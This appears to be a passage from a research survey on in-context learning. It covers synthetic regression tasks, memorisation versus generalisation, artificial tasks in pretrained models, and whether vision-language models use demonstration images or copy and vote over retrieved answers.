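Researchers can rule out recall of real text by training a small transformer from scratch on made-up tasks. A common task is linear regression, in a set-up introduced by Garg and colleagues in 2022. Every prompt has its own hidden list of weights, drawn at random, so memorising answers from training doesn't help. Each demonstration pairs a list of numbers with their weighted sum. With two numbers per input, the demonstrations might be "1, 0 gives 2" and "0, 1 gives −1". The hidden weights are then 2 and −1, so the answer for "3, 2" is 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4.

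The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the weights that make the squared errors on the demonstrations as small as possible. If the rows of X are the inputs and y is the list of answers, the estimated weights and the prediction for a query x are

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy and ŷ = xᵀβ̂

This version needs at least as many independent demonstrations as there are weights. When the answers contain random noise with variance σ², the best prediction uses ridge regression, which replaces XᵀX with XᵀX + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. This pulls the estimated weights towards zero.

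Garg and colleagues found that trained transformers predict about as well as least squares. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) explains why this is not very surprising. If the hidden weights come from a suitable normal distribution, least squares or ridge regression gives the smallest possible average error on the training prompts. Any network that is flexible enough and trains for long enough should approach the same predictions, whatever it computes internally. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also trained a simpler network that ignores the order of the demonstrations. It learned in context too, but less accurately than the transformers.

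Prompts unlike those in training are a better test of whether the network has a general method. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz used inputs of ten numbers each, which in training came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At test time they changed the mean to 2 or 4 but kept the rule for producing answers the same. With a mean of 2, the transformers' predictions got worse gradually, while the simpler network became erratic. With a mean of 4, neither could learn in context.

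Least squares doesn't have this weakness, because without noise it finds the exact weights from ten independent demonstrations wherever the inputs lie. The transformers had therefore learned something that matches least squares on familiar inputs but isn't the general procedure. The larger shift is extreme, though, since a single number of 4 or more would appear in only about one in 30,000 training draws. Other researchers have argued that transformers trained on such tasks carry out steps of gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in ordinary training. According to Niu and colleagues, this is still disputed.

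### From memorised answers to using the context

The regression task never repeats the same hidden weights often enough for the network to memorise them. When training is less varied, memorising can be easier than generalising. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) studies which of the two a one-layer transformer does.

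One experiment used K random items, each with a random label of +1 or −1. Every training prompt contained 100 labelled items, followed by one of them repeated without its label. The network could find the missing label by looking up the matching item in the prompt, or by memorising the labels of all K items in its weights. To distinguish these strategies, one test used prompts made of new items, which the network could solve only from the context. The other ended with an unlabelled item from training that had no match in the prompt, so the network could solve it only from memory.

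The network memorised the labels instead of learning to use the context when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, and did the reverse when there were far more. Close to 10,000, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, and few runs ended up between the two.

Memorising the labels and learning to use the context compete through speed. Training changes the weights only to the extent that doing so reduces the remaining error. If the network memorises the labels first, little error remains to drive learning from the context. If it learns to use the context first, memorising slows down sharply. Nguyen and Reddy show that the network did not run out of room to memorise, because the part that memorises could eventually store all the labels at every size they tested, up to 50,000 items.

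Nguyen and Reddy worked out how long each solution takes. The time needed to learn to use the context grows in proportion to N, the number of labelled items in a prompt. They measured the time needed for memorising in separate experiments and found that it grows roughly as K^0.7. The switch comes at the number of items K* where the two times are equal:

(K*)^0.7 ∝ N, so K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43

Doubling the length of the prompt should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. Training the transformer at different prompt lengths gave a measured exponent of 1.41, close to the prediction.

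A network can also later stop using the context. It continues to memorise slowly after it has learned to look up labels, and training often includes a penalty that shrinks weights that are no longer needed. When Nguyen and Reddy applied this penalty mainly to the attention head, accuracy on new items gradually fell back to chance.

The experiment explains when a network comes to rely on its prompt, but the ability it acquires is simple. The query always has an exact match in the prompt, so the network only has to find that match and copy its label, much as an induction head would. More varied training data can therefore make a network better at copying without making it able to infer rules.

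### Made-up tasks in pretrained models

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues gave artificial tasks like these to Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion weights) and Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion), all trained on real text. Four of the six tasks use random tokens, so their prompts almost certainly did not appear in pretraining. In these four, the model has to repeat a sequence, repeat a sequence interrupted by random tokens, copy the word at a fixed position in a list, or label lists by which word they contain. The other two tasks are translating single words and answering questions about countries that have swapped capitals.

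Plain repetition was easy. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million weights scored 93% or more, which rules out the idea that in-context learning is only recall of training text. Small changes made the tasks much harder. Pythia-12B repeated a ten-token sequence almost perfectly, but managed only 71% when ten random tokens interrupted it. The results for copying a word from a list of four were particularly uneven:

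| Position of the word to copy | Pythia-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Picking one of the four words at random would score 25%. "Copy the second word" is no more complicated than "copy the last word", so a model that had inferred each rule and could apply it should do about equally well on both. A model may copy from the start or end of a list in a simpler way, such as by attending to the nearest word.

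The models were also worse at repeating patterns made of rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated how common each token was from its number in the model's vocabulary, where common tokens tend to come first. For Pythia-12B, the correlation between token number and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training, levelled off after about 20,000 steps and was similar across model sizes. These results contradict the claim by Olsson and colleagues that the copying rule applies whatever the two tokens are.

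Niu and colleagues conclude from these results that in-context learning is neither mere memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, meaning one that works the same way on any symbols. The token-frequency result is fairly weak evidence against such an algorithm, because a model may represent rare tokens less distinctly, and even a perfectly general copying rule would then make more mistakes with them. The failure on middle positions is harder to explain this way, since the words come from the same pool at every position.

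Some findings from small networks do carry over to these models. Pythia-12B acquired plain repetition abruptly, between training steps 512 and 1,000, and Niu and colleagues think this is the same transition that Olsson and colleagues saw. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors also form in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial data. Word translation, by contrast, improved gradually through most of Pythia's training, and larger models did better in a fairly predictable way.

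Conclusions about which mechanism matters most have generalised less well across models. Induction heads accounted for nearly all in-context learning in the smallest attention-only models, yet removing them made little difference to few-shot accuracy in models with over a billion weights. The regression results are even harder to apply to language models, because those networks were trained only on regression prompts, which are rare in the varied text used to train language models. Nguyen and Reddy express a similar reservation about their own theory, because larger models may contain many competing circuits and natural tasks often don't clearly separate memorised answers from those worked out from the prompt.

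## What the images in demonstrations contribute

A demonstration for a vision-language model contains an image as well as text, but the model may not need the image, because it could pick up the format, the label space and even the task from the questions and answers alone. Researchers have tested this by corrupting one part of the demonstrations at a time, much as Min and colleagues did with text. The earliest results suggested that demonstration images contribute almost nothing. Later experiments confirmed this for some tasks but found that the images matter a great deal for others.

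### How a demonstration image reaches the query

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, described the VLM design behind most of the early experiments. Flamingo keeps images out of the text sequence and supplies them through separate layers:

1. A vision encoder and a second network, the resampler, turn each image into 64 visual tokens.
2. New cross-attention layers sit between the layers of an existing language model. In ordinary self-attention, a text token gathers information from earlier text. In cross-attention, it gathers information from visual tokens.
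3. A mask limits each text token to the visual tokens of one image, the last one before it in the prompt.
4. In the next self-attention layer, the query text reads the demonstration text, which has already taken in information from its own images.

With two demonstrations, the mask in the cross-attention layers allows the following:

| Text | Reads image 1 | Reads image 2 | Reads query image |
|---|---|---|---|
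| First demonstration | yes | no | no |
| Second demonstration | no | yes | no |
| Query | no | no | yes |

Suppose the first demonstration shows a red bus, with the text "What colour is the bus? Red". Cross-attention can add details of the photo to the hidden states of these words, and self-attention can then pass those details to the query. Information from the photo can reach the query only through the hidden states of these few words, so an image with no text of its own after it could not affect the query.

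Alayrac and colleagues chose this mask because a model that attends to one image at a time can handle more images than it saw in training. They trained Flamingo on sequences of at most five images, yet it benefited from up to 32 demonstrations. The mask also worked better than letting the text attend to all previous images directly. On VQAv2, a large set of questions about photos, the largest Flamingo model's accuracy rose from 56.3% zero-shot to 63.1% with four demonstrations and 67.6% with 32. The "zero-shot" prompts contained two examples without images, so the model had already seen the answer format. But the full demonstrations added more text as well as images, so the gain doesn't show that the images helped.

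Most current VLMs instead put visual and text tokens in one sequence, which *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) calls the self-attention or fully autoregressive architecture. A query token can then attend directly to every demonstration image. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) compared the two designs and found that the single sequence scored better on average. According to *CASA* (2025), cross-attention models have become scarce, although they were far more competitive in its experiments than earlier reports suggested. These comparisons measure general performance, and a model that can attend directly to the demonstration images doesn't necessarily do so.

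### Question answering without demonstration images

In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) tested how images affect the performance of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, two open reproductions of Flamingo, at answering questions about photos and writing captions. Removing the demonstration images or replacing them with plain white ones left most of the performance intact, and on some datasets hardly changed it. Removing the query image lowered question-answering scores by up to half and captioning scores by nearly 100%, as one would expect when the model lacks the image it is asked about.

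Changes to the text lowered performance much more. It fell substantially when Chen and colleagues replaced the demonstration questions with unrelated ones, and almost to zero when they replaced the answers with random English words. Random words lowered performance less in Min and colleagues' text experiments, where the models could choose only from the permitted answers. Chen and colleagues' VLMs wrote their answers freely, so a model that imitates nonsense answers will score zero even if it could otherwise answer the query correctly. The drop therefore shows that the models follow the kind of answer they are shown, but not that they learn the task from the text.

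A milder change to the text shows more about the role of the images. Chen and colleagues replaced each answer with a different answer to the same question, so a photo of three books might come with the question "How many books are there?" and the answer "5". The new answers were often wrong for their images but still the right kind of answer, and performance fell only slightly. So in question answering, the models made little use of the match between image and answer, just as many text models made little use of the match between review and label.

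Chen and colleagues also looked inside the models. They masked the demonstration images and compared the last token's hidden state in the final layer with its usual value, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The hidden states remained about 90% similar without the demonstration images and became much less similar without the query image, which supports the claim that the query image matters more. But removing the demonstration images could still change an answer, because two vectors of the same length with a cosine of 0.9 differ by about 45% of that length.

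Chen and colleagues attribute this to Flamingo's mask, which they say makes the models concentrate on the latest image because self-attention between words passes on visual details poorly. This is plausible, but the mask can't be the whole explanation, because they saw similar patterns in Qwen-VL, which doesn't have this structure. They acknowledge that training methods and data may also play a part.

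The choice of task may matter even more. Ordinary visual question answering doesn't depend on demonstrations, so even a model that read every demonstration image perfectly would gain little from the images.

### Captioning and classification need the images

Bertini Baldassini and colleagues ran similar tests on a wider range of tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-weight version of IDEFICS. They chose demonstrations at random and either removed the images or replaced them with images from other examples. The table shows results with 16 demonstrations. Captioning scores are CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human ones and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

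| Dataset and task | Intact | Images removed | Random images | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (questions about photos) | 55.4 | 53.2 | 52.9 | 38.5 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 42.6 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 24.7 |
| MS-COCO (captions) | 103.7 | 78.0 | 28.4 | – |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 60.8 | 50.2 | 34.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 49.7 | 39.2 | 6.7 | – |
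| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 23.9 | 16.8 | 2.3 | – |

The question-answering results agree with those of Chen and colleagues. Across these datasets, altering the images typically lowered scores by 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the demonstration questions lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, and replacing them with random questions lowered scores by 9.5. With random questions, the model often answered "no", the most common answer in the dataset, and on VQAv2 it got worse as the number of demonstrations grew.

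In captioning, both the captions and the images in demonstrations help, though the captions help more. Captions without images raised scores by an average of 31 points over zero-shot, presumably because they showed the model what style and vocabulary to use. Adding the matching images raised scores by about 20 more points.

Classification shows the opposite pattern from question answering, with almost all of the benefit from demonstrations depending on the images. The demonstration text is only a class name of one or two words, and giving these names without their images improved accuracy by an average of just 0.47 points over zero-shot. The gain was small partly because Bertini Baldassini and colleagues took the class name spelled most like the model's output as its answer, so learning the exact format helped less.

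Random images did even more harm than missing ones. In the detailed results from Bertini Baldassini and colleagues, accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet without images was about the same as zero-shot on average, but random images pushed it far lower, to 6.7% on CIFAR-100. These results don't support their description of accuracy with random images as also close to zero-shot level.

A captioning or classification demonstration consists only of an image and its text, so replacing the images with random ones has the same effect as assigning random labels. The experiment is therefore a visual version of the one by Min and colleagues, but its result was very different. It is also a much harsher test, because with 100 equally common classes a random image matches its label only about 1% of the time. As the number of demonstrations increased from four to 32, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 20.1% to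 4.8% with random images but rose from 47.7% to 51.2% with the correct ones.

The intact and random-image prompts have an image in every position and contain the same kinds of image and text, differing only in whether each image belongs with its text. A model that did not use the content of demonstration images would score about the same on both, but IDEFICS scored 43 points lower on CIFAR-100 with random images. Information from the demonstration images must therefore have reached the query, even though IDEFICS has the same masked design as Flamingo.

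Compared with no images, random images lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by more than 30 points, while matching images raised it by only about 10. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found that the model overused the dataset's most common words and phrases when it wrote captions with random images. They suggest that mismatched demonstrations lead it to write typical captions instead of describing the query. This would require the model to detect the mismatch, but not to learn anything useful from it.

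The images had less effect on OpenFlamingo in captioning. On MS-COCO with 16 demonstrations, it scored 96.5 with the right images, 93.4 without them and 90.6 with random ones. OpenFlamingo has the same design as IDEFICS, so the design can't explain the difference. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues think the training data might. Both models learned from web pages that mix images with text, but the pages used for IDEFICS had longer texts and fewer duplicate images. Training on documents that connect images with earlier text probably makes a model more likely to do the same. This remains a guess, since nobody trained the two models on the same data. The images mattered more on ImageNet, where random ones lowered OpenFlamingo's accuracy from 18.7% to 6.2%.

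Removing the demonstration images or replacing them with random ones clearly harms classification only on the datasets with many classes. On Hateful Memes, which asks whether a meme is hateful, IDEFICS scored about 52% whether the images were intact, missing or random. That is close to chance, so the model may not have been able to do the task even with intact images.

### Images matter less when the answers already fit

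All these figures come from demonstrations chosen at random. When Bertini Baldassini and colleagues retrieved demonstrations similar to the query, the images lost most of their importance:

| Dataset and choice of demonstrations | Intact | Images removed | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random | 49.7 | 39.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100, retrieved | 75.7 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| MS-COCO, random | 103.7 | 78.0 | 28.4 |
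| MS-COCO, retrieved | 106.4 | 88.0 | 98.1 |

In the retrieved prompts with random images, the class names and captions still came from examples that resembled the query. If the query shows a fox, many of the retrieved labels may be "fox", and the model can do well by choosing among those labels, regardless of the pictures beside them. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Chen and colleagues likewise found that choosing demonstrations by image similarity improved the results of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, but removing the images from the chosen demonstrations made almost no difference.

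An experiment with retrieved demonstrations can therefore make a model appear to ignore images when it doesn't. Random images lowered IDEFICS's score on MS-COCO by 75 points when the demonstrations were random, but by only 8 when they were retrieved. The model and task were the same, but the text of the retrieved demonstrations reveals more about the answer.

### Text-rich pictures and medical images

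Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected in *From Introspection to Best Practices* that earlier conclusions rested on captioning and general question answering. They tested models of 4 to 80 billion weights on tasks that included medical images, pictures from unusual sensors, and extracting information from pictures full of text. In some tests, they kept the text fixed and removed the demonstration images, replaced them with black, white or random ones, added noise to them, or changed their order. In others, they kept the images and corrupted the questions or answers.

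For IDEFICS-80B with four demonstrations, changing the images made little difference in the medical tasks or in the tasks with unusual kinds of picture. Damaging the questions or answers in the demonstrations clearly lowered scores on two sets of medical questions, one about pathology slides and one about radiology scans. But on a third medical dataset, of skin lesions, changing the text also made little difference.

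The results were different for extracting information from text-rich images, where the model has to find a particular entry in a picture of a document, such as the total on a receipt. Removing or replacing the demonstration images lowered accuracy, sometimes to well below the zero-shot level. Adding noise to the images had little effect, probably because the writing was still legible. Damaging the questions or answers also brought accuracy below zero-shot. The images may matter because an answer such as "12.40" means little on its own. Together with the receipt, it shows which of the many numbers the question refers to and how to copy it.

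This is the study's main evidence that demonstration images can matter, but it is fairly weak. IDEFICS-80B answered at most 3 of the 200 test questions correctly, so Xu and colleagues used the smaller but newer IDEFICS2-8B for this task. With four intact demonstrations, it answered 30 correctly (15%). Chance typically moves a score at that level by about 2.5 percentage points, so small differences between the kinds of damage to the demonstrations mean little.

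The task is a more likely explanation for the importance of the images than the switch to IDEFICS2, because Xu and colleagues report broadly similar patterns on the other tasks for all their models, including IDEFICS2-8B. The main results alone don't rule out the model's design as the cause, since IDEFICS2 places visual tokens in the main sequence.

The three perturbation studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Text dominates in ordinary question answering, where a demonstration image gives little information about how to answer the next question. Images matter when the demonstration text is uninformative without them, as with a class name or a number from a receipt. The claim that text drives multimodal in-context learning therefore applies to particular tasks, not to VLMs in general.

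### Seven captioning models and where they attend

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven VLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters on captioning. Some had been trained on documents that interleave several images with text, and others only on single images paired with text. The first group generally improved or held steady as demonstrations were added, while the second got worse. The most extreme case was LLaVA v1.5, which scored zero with eight or more demonstrations. The second group may have got worse because its training never included more than one image at a time.

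Blacking out the demonstration images made little difference to most of the models. Removing them completely had more varied effects:

- Idefics2, before instruction tuning, and one version of InstructBLIP got much worse, especially with few demonstrations.
- OpenFlamingo hardly changed.
- The two LLaVA models and the other version of InstructBLIP improved.

The Idefics2 result shows why removing images is a poor test of whether a model uses their content. Replacing the images with black ones reduced the model's performance only slightly, but removing them reduced it a lot. The model seems to need an image in each position, whatever the image shows. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that captions alone break the interleaved pattern of images and text the model was trained on.

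They conclude that these models do not "see" the images in their context. However, they chose demonstrations that were visually similar to the query, and IDEFICS also made little use of the images under that condition. The captions came from similar photos, so they might already have been close to the right answer. Black images also don't contradict their captions, so they can't mislead a model as random images misled IDEFICS. With randomly chosen demonstrations and mismatched photos, some of the seven models might have been more sensitive to images.

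Dos Santos and colleagues also measured attention in each layer as they added demonstrations. In most models, attention to visual tokens was highest in the earliest layers, fell sharply, rose and fell again in the middle layers, and increased towards the end. The pattern was similar for every number of demonstrations. But they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show where attention peaks but not how much the images receive in total, or whether that total changes as demonstrations are added.

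In attention maps for prompts with five demonstrations, Idefics2 and LLaVA attended most to the opening words of the prompt and to its end, which contains the query image, the instruction and the words already generated. Before instruction tuning, Idefics2 attended to the query image and the last few demonstration images in early layers, then to the demonstration captions in later ones. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave attended very little to the demonstration images. InstructBLIP attended mostly to images and little to captions, yet it was one of the models that got worse with more demonstrations, so attending to demonstration images isn't enough to benefit from them.

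### Instruction tuning and reliance on demonstrations

Idefics2 was the only model that dos Santos and colleagues tested both before and after instruction tuning. The tuned version wrote much better captions with no demonstrations and did equally well with short and detailed instructions. But it gained less from demonstrations, and with them it scored about 20 CIDEr points below the untuned version. After the first layer, it also seemed not to use the middle of the prompt, where most of the demonstrations are.

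This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned text models rely more on their priors. But their test used demonstrations with flipped labels, whereas Idefics2 made less use of demonstrations that were helpful. A model trained to carry out instructions directly may have less need to infer the task from examples, but that doesn't explain why its final score would be lower.

The evidence for this trade-off comes from one pair of models on one kind of task. Captioning scores also reward matching the style of the reference captions, which in MS-COCO are short and plain. If instruction tuning taught Idefics2 to write captions in a different style, it could score lower even if it used the demonstrations just as well. The attention maps make reduced reliance on demonstrations more likely, but they can't rule out a change in style as the cause.

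### Newer models on tasks that need the images

Researchers still disagree about whether current VLMs learn from demonstration images, according to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026). The best evidence that they can comes from tasks built so that the text alone doesn't determine the answer. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which puts visual tokens in the main sequence, on five such tasks, using an instruction that didn't state what the task was.

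| Demonstrations given to Qwen3-VL-8B | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| Images shuffled among demonstrations | 37.7% | 36.1% |
| Answers shuffled among demonstrations | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| No demonstrations | 32.2% | 32.4% |

With four demonstrations, shuffling the images lowered the score by 30.5 points, leaving it only slightly higher than with no demonstrations. A model that ignored demonstration images would have scored the same after the shuffle. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) likewise removed most of the few-shot gain in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 by spreading attention evenly over the image tokens.

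Shuffling the answers lowered performance by almost the same amount as shuffling the images. The two results could hardly have differed much, because each demonstration is an image and an answer under one general instruction, so both shuffles produce the same kind of mismatched pairs. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence for Shabtay and colleagues' conclusion that the rule lies in the pairs and not in either half alone. The model's better performance with correct demonstrations shows that it uses the images.

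Shabtay and colleagues also measured how much attention the query text pays to the images in the demonstrations. For each attention head, they calculated a visual share:

visual share = attention to demonstration images / (attention to demonstration images + attention to demonstration text)

They describe this share as low in the original Qwen3-VL-8B and conclude that the model underuses the images. Yet the same model lost 30.5 points when the images were shuffled, so images can receive a low share of attention and still have a large effect on the answer. A head needs little attention to pick up a crucial detail, and the demonstration text may already carry information from the images, as it does in Flamingo. This is also a reason for caution about the attention maps of dos Santos and colleagues.

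When Shabtay and colleagues blocked attention to the demonstration text, 19.9% of the freed attention moved to the demonstration images when the prompt had one demonstration, and 24.6% when it had four. The model evidently shifts some attention to the images when the text is unavailable, but most of the freed attention goes elsewhere.

*Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why the same model might use images in one task and ignore them in another. It measures how much the demonstration images reveal about the answer beyond what the text already reveals. In the usual notation of information theory, this is

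I(Y; V | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, V)

Y is the answer to the query, T is the text of the demonstrations and V is their images. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer when the query is known. If the query asks for the colour of a plainly visible bus, the demonstration images remove no uncertainty and the value is zero. If the query shows 4 and 2 with a hidden operation, the answer could be 6, 2 or 8. If the demonstration text leaves these equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and demonstration images that reveal the operation remove all of it.

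*Taming Visual Neglect* proves that when the images add nothing to the text, ignoring them is optimal, in the sense of keeping only information that helps to predict the answer. When they do add something, a model that uses them can do better than one that reads only the text. The models in the early question-answering experiments were therefore not necessarily failing when they ignored the images. But the theorem describes an ideal model, and a real VLM has to work out whether the images in a particular prompt are useful. One trained mostly on prompts in which images add little might keep ignoring them in tasks that need them.

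## Copying and voting over retrieved examples

IDEFICS lost little performance when images were removed from demonstrations that resembled the query, probably because the demonstrations' answers already fitted the query. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues also tested whether the model outperforms a simple vote over the answers in such demonstrations.

### How similarity retrieval works

RICES is short for "Retrieval-based In-Context Example Selection". Alayrac and colleagues tried it with Flamingo, using a frozen vision encoder to find similar images, according to *Cache-of-Thought* (2025). Bertini Baldassini and colleagues used CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space. Each stored example i receives the score

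S_i = s(image_i, query image) + s(text_i, query text)

where s is CLIP's similarity score. The text is the question, so captioning and classification use only the image term. The N highest-scoring examples go into the prompt in order of increasing similarity, with the closest one just before the query. Dos Santos and colleagues also put the closest example last, because models tend to give the last demonstrations more weight.

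Whether retrieving demonstrations by image or by question works better depends on the dataset. On VQAv2, with 16 demonstrations, IDEFICS scored 56.0% with retrieval by image alone and 52.4% by question alone. On OK-VQA, where questions need outside knowledge, it scored 44.0% by image and 46.7% by question.

Retrieval helped most in classification, raising ImageNet accuracy from 23.9% to 75.2%. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 16 random demonstrations include the query's class less than 2% of the time, whereas photos similar to the query often share its class.

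### A vote weighted by similarity

The baseline is a similarity-weighted vote over the retrieved examples, which makes no use of the VLM:

prediction = argmax over R of Σ e^(S_i), summed over the examples i whose answer is R

Suppose the query shows a fox and retrieval finds four photos:

| Label of retrieved photo | Similarity S | Weight e^S |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.95 | 2.59 |
| fox | 0.80 | 2.23 |
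| fox | 0.78 | 2.18 |
| wolf | 0.75 | 2.12 |

"Fox" wins with 4.41, against 2.59 for "dog" and 2.12 for "wolf", although the closest photo shows a dog. The weights are so similar that the weighted vote is almost a plain majority vote.

Other versions favour close matches more strongly. Tip-Adapter, a few-shot method described in *Vision-Language Model-Based Phase-OTDR Event Classification* (2026), uses the weight e^(−β(1−S)), where β sets how quickly the weight falls as S decreases. With β = 10, "dog" would win by 0.61 to 0.25. Tip-Adapter also adds CLIP's zero-shot score for each class, so it combines the vote with a prior.

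### IDEFICS against the vote

The table compares the vote with IDEFICS, using 16 demonstrations. For the last column, the experimenters retrieved the demonstrations whose answers most closely matched the query's true answer. They call this an "oracle" because it uses the true answer, which wouldn't be available in practice. Captioning scores are CIDEr, and the rest are percentages. Rendered SST-2 consists of film reviews shown as images of text.

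| Dataset | IDEFICS, random | IDEFICS, retrieved | Vote | IDEFICS, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (classification) | 49.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 92.0 |
| ImageNet (classification) | 23.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 | 99.6 |
| Hateful Memes (two classes) | 52.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 100.0 |
| Rendered SST-2 (two classes) | 57.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| VQAv2 (questions) | 55.4 | 56.3 | 43.1 | 83.0 |
| OK-VQA (questions) | 42.6 | 46.9 | 15.1 | 75.9 |
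| MS-COCO (captions) | 103.7 | 106.4 | 59.0 | 139.0 |

The vote beat IDEFICS on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at every prompt length from 4 to 32 demonstrations. On the two-class datasets, IDEFICS beat the vote only with longer prompts, and by at most 2.4 points. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues conclude that in-context learning with retrieved examples is useless for classification. This is fair practical advice for IDEFICS, since the vote takes less compute and is about as accurate or better.

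Voting did much worse than IDEFICS in captioning and most question answering. It can only repeat a whole answer from the examples, and a caption written for one photo rarely fits another. IDEFICS must therefore do more than vote in these tasks, though it could still be adapting phrases from the captions it was shown.

### Changing the answers in the prompt

If IDEFICS relies on the most common label among the retrieved examples, making the labels equally common should lower its accuracy. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues balanced the labels on the two-class datasets by retrieving the nearest examples from each class separately. With 16 demonstrations, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3% on Hateful Memes and from 82.8% to 77.3% on Rendered SST-2. They report that voting over the retrieved examples also got worse, and infer that the model uses the distribution of answers instead of learning.

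The inference is too strong. If most of the photos nearest to a query are hateful memes, that is evidence about the query, and a good learner would use it. Balancing the classes removes this evidence and brings in less similar examples. A majority vote over eight examples of each class would also be a tie, yet IDEFICS scored 77.3% on Rendered SST-2, about 20 points more than with random demonstrations. It must have used similarity or position as well as label counts.

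Random labels had a far larger effect. When the prompt kept the retrieved images but gave them random labels, IDEFICS's accuracy on CIFAR-100 dropped to 2.1%, well below the 40.0% it scored with no demonstrations. The labels in the prompt evidently overrode what the model could already recognise. This fits copying, but wrong labels would also mislead a model that learned from its examples.

With the oracle, IDEFICS can copy the right answer from its demonstrations. If the correct answer is "yes", for example, all the demonstrations can have that answer. Scores rose by about 27 points on VQAv2 and 33 on MS-COCO compared with ordinary retrieval, but there was no such gain on two multiple-choice datasets, MMMU and ScienceQA. These results show that the model can make good use of a matching answer, but not how often it depends on one in ordinary prompts.

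Bertini Baldassini and colleagues used regression to test which kinds of similarity predict the score. For question answering with retrieved demonstrations, the coefficient was 0.98 for similarity between the shown answers and the true answer, and 0.02 for similarity between images. But the rank correlation between average answer similarity and score was only 0.33 on VQAv2, so most of the variation in score has other causes. Questions whose retrieved neighbours share an answer may also be easier, which could explain part of the correlation.

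### Copying the last answer

To test directly for copying, the experimenters counted how often the model's whole output matched a demonstration's answer, excluding "yes" and "no" answers. In question answering with retrieved demonstrations, the output matched the last answer in about 12% of cases, regardless of the number of demonstrations. In captioning, the rate was 24% with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. With random demonstrations, exact matches were extremely rare.

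The captioning figure is the better evidence of copying, because two people seldom write exactly the same caption, whereas a one-word answer can match by coincidence. For example, a model that looks at a red bus and answers "red" will match any demonstration with the same answer. The counting method also favours the last position, because when several demonstrations matched, it counted only the latest one.

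The last demonstration is also the most similar one, so these rates don't separate the effect of recency from that of similarity. With the order reversed, IDEFICS copied the last answer less often, so similarity matters, but it still tended to copy later answers more than earlier ones. The regression results are less clear. With four captioning demonstrations in reversed order, the last answer still predicted the score best. In question answering it predicted the score worst, which suggests that similarity mattered more there.

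*What Factors Affect Multi-Modal In-Context Learning?* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared random order with placing similar examples first or last, and found almost no difference. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of order depends on the task. Reversing 16 demonstrations changed IDEFICS's VQAv2 and MS-COCO scores by about 1 point, but lowered its accuracy on Rendered SST-2 by 15 points. Qin and colleagues also mostly used three demonstrations, which limits how much order can matter.

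They also found a smaller benefit from retrieval, averaging 3.84 points over random demonstrations across six VLMs and four kinds of task. Retrieval by image and text together worked best on average. More demonstrations helped with captioning and question answering but not with multi-step reasoning, and Qin and colleagues report that performance declined with more than three.

Recency effects have also appeared in newer models. *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 VLMs on 111 medical problems with expert-written demonstrations. Putting the most relevant demonstration last improved performance by up to 71%. On open-ended questions, a baseline that picked one of the shown answers at random scored 27.9%. Seven of the 15 models scored lower, while GPT-4o reached 49.9%. Huang and colleagues also report cases in which VLMs copied answers instead of learning from the demonstrations.

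Imitation can also inflate scores. On SMMILE, a language model grader gave two large Qwen2.5-VL models about 42% when they had demonstrations, while medical experts gave the same models 31% to 33%. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the grader accepted answers that matched the demonstrations' wording but were not clinically adequate.

### What equal accuracy can show

A model that only matches a vote over the retrieved examples could still be learning, because nearest-neighbour prediction is a learning method. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) calls this method "learning-free" because it only stores examples, but storing them counts as learning under de Wynter's definition if the error on new cases is low. The vote also counts as learning in the strict sense used by Min and colleagues, because it depends on which answer belongs to which input. However,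 it has no general rule that would work for queries unlike any of the examples.

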